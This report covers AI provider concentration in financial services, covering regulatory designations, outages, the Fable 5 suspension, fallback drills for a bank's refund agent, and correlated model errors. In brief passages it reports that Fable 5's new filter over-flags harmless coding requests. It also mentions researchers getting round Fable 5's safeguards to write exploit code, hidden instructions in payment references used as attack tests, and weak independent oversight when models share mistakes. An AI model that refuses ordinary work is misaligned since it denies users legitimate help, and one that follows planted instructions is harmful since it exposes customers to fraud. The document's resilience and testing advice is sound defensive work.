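The UK survey suggests that the largest providers have become more dominant as a group, even as OpenAI's share has fallen at the biggest banks. The three largest providers of models through an API accounted for 54% of reported relationships in 2026, and the three largest cloud providers for 79%, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the equivalent figures were 44% for models and 73% for cloud. These findings are compatible with Evident's,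 because a firm that moves work from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google reduces OpenAI's share but not necessarily the top three's combined share.

The two UK surveys can be compared only roughly, because the respondents and some questions changed and most of the 2026 detail comes from the 105 firms that answered the full survey. Like Evident, the regulators counted without weighting by importance. Lewis Silkin's lawyers note that firms rated many cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, but that only a minority had tested exit plans.

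Many firms use models from more than one developer. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. These shares add up to 183%, so respondents used at least 1.8 developers on average. But a firm that uses several developers may still be unable to replace one with another. For example, a bank that uses OpenAI for refunds and Google for translation may have no fallback for either task.

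Other recent publications mostly explain why concentration could be harmful, with less attention to measuring it. In November 2026 the ECB published a paper on AI and financial stability that drew on surveys and on evidence from banks and investment funds. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that firms can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks. For example, a fault in one model could affect one bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection on the same day. The paper also called for better data on how firms use AI.

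Moody's, the credit rating agency, warned in August of "systemic dependency", in which an outage at one large provider spreads quickly across customers and industries. It also warned of "vendor dependence", in which a few dominant companies gain power over prices, as Eastern Eye reports. Higher prices would hurt even a bank whose models never went down, so the register could usefully include annual spending on each developer. Moody's also saw limits to the danger, because large banks have long experience negotiating technology contracts, control their own data, and can use open models for some work, according to InfoCom's *Moody’s* (2026).

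The trade association techUK argues that UK financial firms can keep control without owning the technology, provided they have real choice. The launch notice for techUK's *The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026) raises the question of how firms could keep serving customers if a supplier changed its terms, retired a model or had an outage. The paper's recommendations include contract terms on model withdrawal and more consistent checks on suppliers, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). techUK represents technology companies, which would rather sell more AI to banks than see regulators restrict it, but its advice on model withdrawal is sound.

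### What one firm's register cannot reveal

A bank can calculate its own index precisely and still know almost nothing about the risk to the banking system. Suppose a sector has three banks of equal size and three available developers:

| | Each bank uses a different developer | Every bank splits its work equally among all three | Every bank uses the same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bank's index | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
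| The sector's index | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| If a developer in use fails | One bank loses all its model work | All three lose a third | All three lose everything |

A bank with an index of 1 can't tell from its own register whether the sector is in the first position or the last. The sector's index is the same in the first and second positions, but the consequences are quite different. If one bank's systems fail, its customers may be able to use another bank. If every bank loses a third of its work and that third is fraud screening, criminals can attack all three at once. Anyone assessing the sector therefore needs to know which functions depend on which developer, as well as the total shares.

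Fallbacks create a similar problem. Thirty banks with the same main developer might each name the same second developer as their fallback and test it successfully when demand is normal. If the main developer then failed, all 30 would ask the second one for capacity at the same time, as would the main developer's customers in other industries. Only someone who could see all 30 registers would notice this risk in advance.

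Banks could combine their registers through a trade association or a joint audit group. But sharing a register would reveal a bank's suppliers and weak points to its competitors, and a combined register would help an attacker choose targets. Developers can't easily compile one either, since they may not know which banks use their models through a cloud provider or inside another company's software.

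Supervisors are the most realistic candidates to combine firms' registers because they can demand them and keep them confidential. EU supervisors already do this. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three financial supervisory authorities began selecting critical providers by collecting data from firms' DORA registers. Article 31 of DORA requires them to consider how many firms rely on a provider, how important those firms are, how hard the provider is to replace, and whether critical functions depend on it. The legal test also counts reliance through subcontractors.

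But if half the banks that use a developer's model leave it out of the supply chains in their registers, supervisors will underestimate its importance. An expert group convened by the Bank of England identified limited visibility into AI supply chains as one reason these dependencies matter, according to Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England*. The group, which included employees of Amazon and Microsoft, asked for more transparency and expected AI use to grow faster than the ability to replace providers. Financial supervisors also see only part of the demand for a model, since hospitals, airlines and government departments don't file registers with them.

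### Whether any model developer is a designated critical provider

As of early December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK had designated OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is AI models. Google is a partial exception because it develops the Gemini models and its cloud business is on both lists.

The EU's list still has the 19 companies the authorities named in November 2025. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no date. CNA also reports that Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected an AI company to be on the list "sooner rather than later".

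In the UK, the Treasury decides which companies become critical third parties. It designated the first four, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, on 10 July 2026, according to techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Parliament's Treasury Committee had called in January for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to City AM's *UK financial system exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. The list now includes the cloud companies but no specialist AI developers. A government plan published in July calls for an assessment of "critical AI and cloud providers", which techUK thinks could eventually extend to frontier developers.

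Designation would give a bank some indirect help because supervisors could examine the developer's resilience, which a single customer would struggle to do. In the UK, a designated company also has to tell affected customers about serious incidents. But UK oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic, and Wraight notes that UK firms remain responsible for their own checks and contingency plans when they use a designated company. If regulators designated OpenAI, the customer-service bank would still need a fallback for the refund agent and a measurement of how long switching to it takes.

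## Replacing a provider that fails, changes or is withdrawn

A fallback is the model, older system or manual process that takes over when the main model is unavailable or unfit. In September's test, the customer-service bank took nine hours to move its refund agent to its fallback. In June 2026, firms that had built on Anthropic's newest model lost it on a Friday evening, within hours of a government order.

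### How customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review call it the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

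Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that day. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Customers lost access regardless of whether that claim was correct.

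Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised only to restore access there "as quickly as possible".

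Fable 5 also returned with a new filter that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Under the bank's own rules, a change like this requires a full validation before customers use the model again, so the bank would have needed its fallback for longer than the suspension lasted.

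### What a dependent firm could have prepared

No customer could have known the date in advance, and a notice clause would not have helped because the order took effect immediately. On 12 June, customers also could not tell whether they would need a substitute for a weekend or permanently.

Firms could have controlled how fast they adopted Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. A bank that repeats its full validation before each upgrade would still have been testing the model while its customers used the previous one. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review single out software that automatically adopts the latest model as a particular risk.

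A firm could also have known where it used the model. The lawyers advised companies to look for indirect connections, such as sales platforms and coding tools, and to check model names, aliases and routing rules for anything that still pointed to Fable 5. A complete concentration register would already have listed most of these. The lawyers also recommended recording when access stopped and which model replaced it.

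Opus 4.8 was an obvious substitute, but the lawyers warned that a firm might have to review its validation procedures, data restrictions and promises to customers before switching. If the bank had done that review in May, it could have switched on Friday night. Without it, the bank would have had to choose between an unreviewed model and no service.

### Outages and the Pentagon's ban

Most interruptions are much shorter. On 21 November 2026, a 211-minute outage affected both ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. At the worst point, 75% of requests failed, according to *OpenAI's 3.5-Hour Outage Failed 75% of ChatGPT Requests* (Faisal, 2026). Scheduled maintenance had disabled both copies of a database that OpenAI used to check customers' credentials. A firm that bought directly from OpenAI could not have relied on an older OpenAI model, because requests to that model went through the same check.

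If the bank's 10,000 daily conversations arrive at an even rate, about 1,465 would begin during an outage of that length. If switching took nine hours, the fallback would be ready more than five hours after the outage ended. The bank therefore needs software that switches models automatically within seconds, and a plan for a withdrawal that lasts weeks.

*Claude API Outage History*, a log kept by the monitoring company Pingoru, lists 104 incidents since 18 March 2026, averaging 23 minutes each. The count includes minor faults, such as a delay in crediting customers' payments. A more serious incident that March lasted 9 hours and 10 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026).

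A firm can also lose the right to use a model that still works. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The resulting order gave the department 180 days to remove all Anthropic products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in work for the department (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

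The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the courts have ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The second designation remains in force in the meantime, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology as well as direct ones.

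The ban doesn't affect a retail bank with no defence work. A contractor that used Claude for defence work had some time to replace it, but couldn't switch to an older Claude model, because the ban covers all of Anthropic's products.

### Preparing the fallback

The bank should store, outside the vendor's products, everything it needs to rebuild the agent. This includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the conversation histories, and the test cases with their results. Developers use somewhat different formats for tool requests, so the bank can describe its tools in one neutral format and write a small program to translate for each model. It should also note what would replace any feature it uses that only one vendor offers.

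A prompt that works on one model may work badly on another, so the team should write and freeze a separate prompt for the second model. It should then put the complete fallback system through the same boundary tests, including the 500 fee questions, the hidden instructions in payment references and the attempts to get a $950 refund. It also needs to try new attacks, because the second model will have weaknesses that the first one lacks.

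If a provider fails mid-conversation, the replacement model needs the conversation so far. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested this by planting a distinctive fact early in each conversation, making the first provider fail at a chosen point and then asking the second provider about the fact. The second model almost never gave the fact correctly when the switching software forwarded only the customer's latest message, but did so in 99.2% of 750 cases when the software forwarded the whole conversation. The researchers work for a company that sells such software, and the comparison makes it look better than it should, because a system that discards the history is bound to fail the test. Many firms already send the whole conversation with every request. The result is a more useful warning for a firm that lets its vendor store conversations, because an outage can make that history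 unavailable too.

Pandey and Singh's stress test found that, with 100 conversations running at once, software that retried failed requests at fixed intervals kept the second provider above its rate limit and locked everyone out. The remedy was to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay, so that the retries spread out. Simultaneous switches between providers also corrupted the software's shared records. In a bank, a fault like that might give one customer an answer based on another's account, so the firm's own test should check for it.

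If the first model fails after the refund tool has paid but before the customer gets a reply, the second model may request the same refund again. The bank can prevent a double payment by giving each refund a unique number and having the tool refuse to pay the same number twice.

### Running a drill

The bank should eventually test the switch with live traffic, because a test copy may not reveal that the second vendor's account has a low rate limit or that the only manager who can approve the switch is on holiday. It can start with 1% of conversations while staff watch, then move all of them for two hours on an ordinary weekday. It should run at least one drill outside office hours.

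The team should time each stage separately. Suppose the nine hours in September broke down like this:

| Stage | Time taken | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice that the main model has failed | 40 minutes | An automatic alarm |
| A manager approves the switch | 2 hours | Authority given in advance to whoever is on duty |
| Engineers fix the format of refund requests | 5 hours | A weekly test of the second model |
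| The second vendor raises the rate limit | 1 hour 20 minutes | A higher limit agreed beforehand |

None of these delays depends on how good the second model is, and the bank can remove most of them before the next drill.

The bank also needs to measure how much quality it would lose. Suppose the main model answers 490 of the 500 fee questions correctly and the fallback answers 475. If every conversation included one such question, the fallback would give 300 more wrong answers a day, or 5,400 over the 18 days before the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. The bank might accept the extra errors for an afternoon but not for three weeks. It could limit the harm by lowering the maximum refund to $50 while the fallback is running, or having staff approve every payment.

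The drill should include switching back to the main model. That model may have changed while it was out of use, so the bank should rerun its regression set before returning customers to it.

### Four fallbacks for the refund agent

Published costs for fallbacks are scarce. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested models from six developers on 41 research tasks using invented financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, an answer cost about 5 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 cents with Fable 5 and 15 cents with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, the costs rose to 29, 64 and 81 cents. A refund conversation is a different task, but a bank that pays $400,000 a year for 10,000 conversations a day also spends about 11 cents on each.

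The table uses the lower figures for closed models. The figures for the other options are based on the assumptions that the bank rents 16 graphics processors at $3 an hour each and that a staff member who costs $30 an hour spends six minutes on each conversation.

| Fallback | Rough daily cost | Cases above in which it would have helped | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | $1,100 | The June suspension | It shares the developer's outages and legal troubles, and may retire soon |
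| A rival's closed model | $500–$1,500 | All three | Rate limits, unfamiliar weaknesses, or the rival's own withdrawal |
| Open-weight model that the bank hosts | $1,150, whether or not the bank uses it, plus engineers | All three | Lower quality, too few processors, or a fault that the bank has to fix itself |
| Staff | $4,500 for 1,500 conversations | All three, on a small scale | The other 8,500 customers wait, and tired staff make mistakes |

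The older model is the quickest substitute because the bank probably still has the prompt and test results from when it last used it. It would have been enough in June. For an outage at the developer, the bank needs the rival's model and a contract that lets it send customers' data there. Keeping that model ready costs only $75 a week in usage fees, for 500 questions at 15 cents each. Most of the expense is staff time to repeat the attacks and review the results.

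An open-weight model gives the best protection against withdrawal, because the developer can't switch off the bank's copy. A bank outside the United States might value that more than a US bank would, given the risk of export orders. But the bank would have to maintain the model and its filters. If it ran the model in the same cloud as everything else, a cloud outage could stop the model too.

Staff can't handle the full volume, and staffing for it would cost $30,000 a day even if the bank could find the people. But a web page can answer most fee questions, and most refunds can wait until the next day, so staff can concentrate on customers who are in difficulty or disputing a card payment. Staff also need tools that don't fail at the same time as the agent. On 13 November 2026, Claude's API had problems during a separate Microsoft 365 outage that affected Outlook and Teams (Hindustan Times,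 *Claude suffers two outages in one day*). A bank whose manual process ran on Outlook could have lost its agent and its fallback on the same afternoon.

A rival provider's model is the best general fallback for this bank, but if only one version is withdrawn, the older model is the first choice. Staff should handle the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Whether a second vendor is an independent check

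Once the bank has paid for two models, it could use one to check the other, but models often fail on the same questions. Two models that each give a wrong answer in 2% of conversations would both be wrong in only 0.04%, or four conversations a day, if their errors were independent. Shared failures would make that figure higher.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In the first set this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at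 random. In the second it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

Buying from another company made little difference. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that, in the first set, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than two weak ones, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. A bank that chooses the two best models it can find, as it naturally will, is therefore likely to get two that make similar mistakes.

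Models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others, so comparing their shared mistakes with random guessing can exaggerate how alike two models are. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how likely each wrong answer was to be chosen. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more shared failure than chance would produce.

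They also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together, using only the models' replies to unrelated, open-ended prompts. They compressed each pair's replies together, as a zip program would, because replies with similar patterns take up less space that way. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore help, but the association was modest, and the researchers did not test whether such pairs work better as a team.

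Sánchez's finance tasks are closer to a bank's work. The correlation between two developers' results averaged 0.43. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model was equally likely to fail a task whether or not the other failed it. But Sánchez found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, and the correlation fell to 0.21 under provisional corrected scoring. Neither figure is precise, because there were only 41 tasks.

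The bank can still use them to see how much correlation matters. If both models have the same error rate p, and the correlation between their errors is φ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + φp(1 − p)

At an error rate of 2%, both models would be wrong in four conversations a day if their errors were independent, about 45 if the errors had a correlation of 0.21, and about 88 if the correlation were 0.43. If the models also gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, as in Kim and colleagues' first set, about 27 errors a day at the lower correlation and 53 at the higher would pass the check because the models agreed.

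Majority votes among several models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Including weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, so the result can't be attributed to shared errors alone.

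Mixing models helps somewhat. For code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that majority voting brought less than half the improvement it would have brought if failures had been independent, though different models did better together than copies of the same one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which voting among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

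The bank can measure how much the two models' errors overlap on its own 500 fee questions. Suppose each model gets ten wrong. If the errors were independent, the models would usually have no wrong answers on the same question. If they share six, the second model can expose at most four of the first one's ten mistakes. Ten errors are too few for a reliable estimate, so the bank should add harder questions and repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

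A second model won't catch a mistake in material the bank gives to both models. If the fee schedule still lists a $35 charge that has been abolished, two good models will both quote it. A member of staff who knows the fee no longer exists would spot the error, and so would anyone who compared the schedule with the charges in the ledger.

A second vendor is therefore a more reliable way to keep the service running than to get an independent judgement. The ideal fallback behaves exactly like the main model, including its mistakes, so that customers notice nothing, whereas a checker is useful only where it makes different mistakes. The bank can still have staff review every case where the two models disagree, since at least one must be wrong if the question has a single right answer. But it shouldn't treat agreement as proof that an answer is right.

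### Whether the ability to leave strengthens a challenge

A tested fallback makes it easier for the bank's validator to challenge the model. When the validator finds a serious flaw, the product team can object that switching the agent off would leave 10,000 customers a day without service. That objection is much weaker if the last drill took 40 minutes and the fallback gave 15 fewer correct answers out of 500. The validator can then recommend replacing the model and show what the replacement would involve.

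The effect on the vendor is less certain. A credible threat to leave may win a lower price or longer notice, but probably not an audit. A large developer may not mind losing a $400,000 account, and if the bank splits its spending between two vendors, it becomes a smaller customer of each.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an extreme test of this kind of pressure, because the department had a $200 million contract and could do far more than switch suppliers. According to Anthropic's court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions on the department's use except those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It lost the business after keeping those two. The comparison with a bank is loose, since the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and a bank would usually want more information.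 But the dispute suggests that a customer who can leave may win some concessions and will still need another supplier if the vendor refuses the rest.
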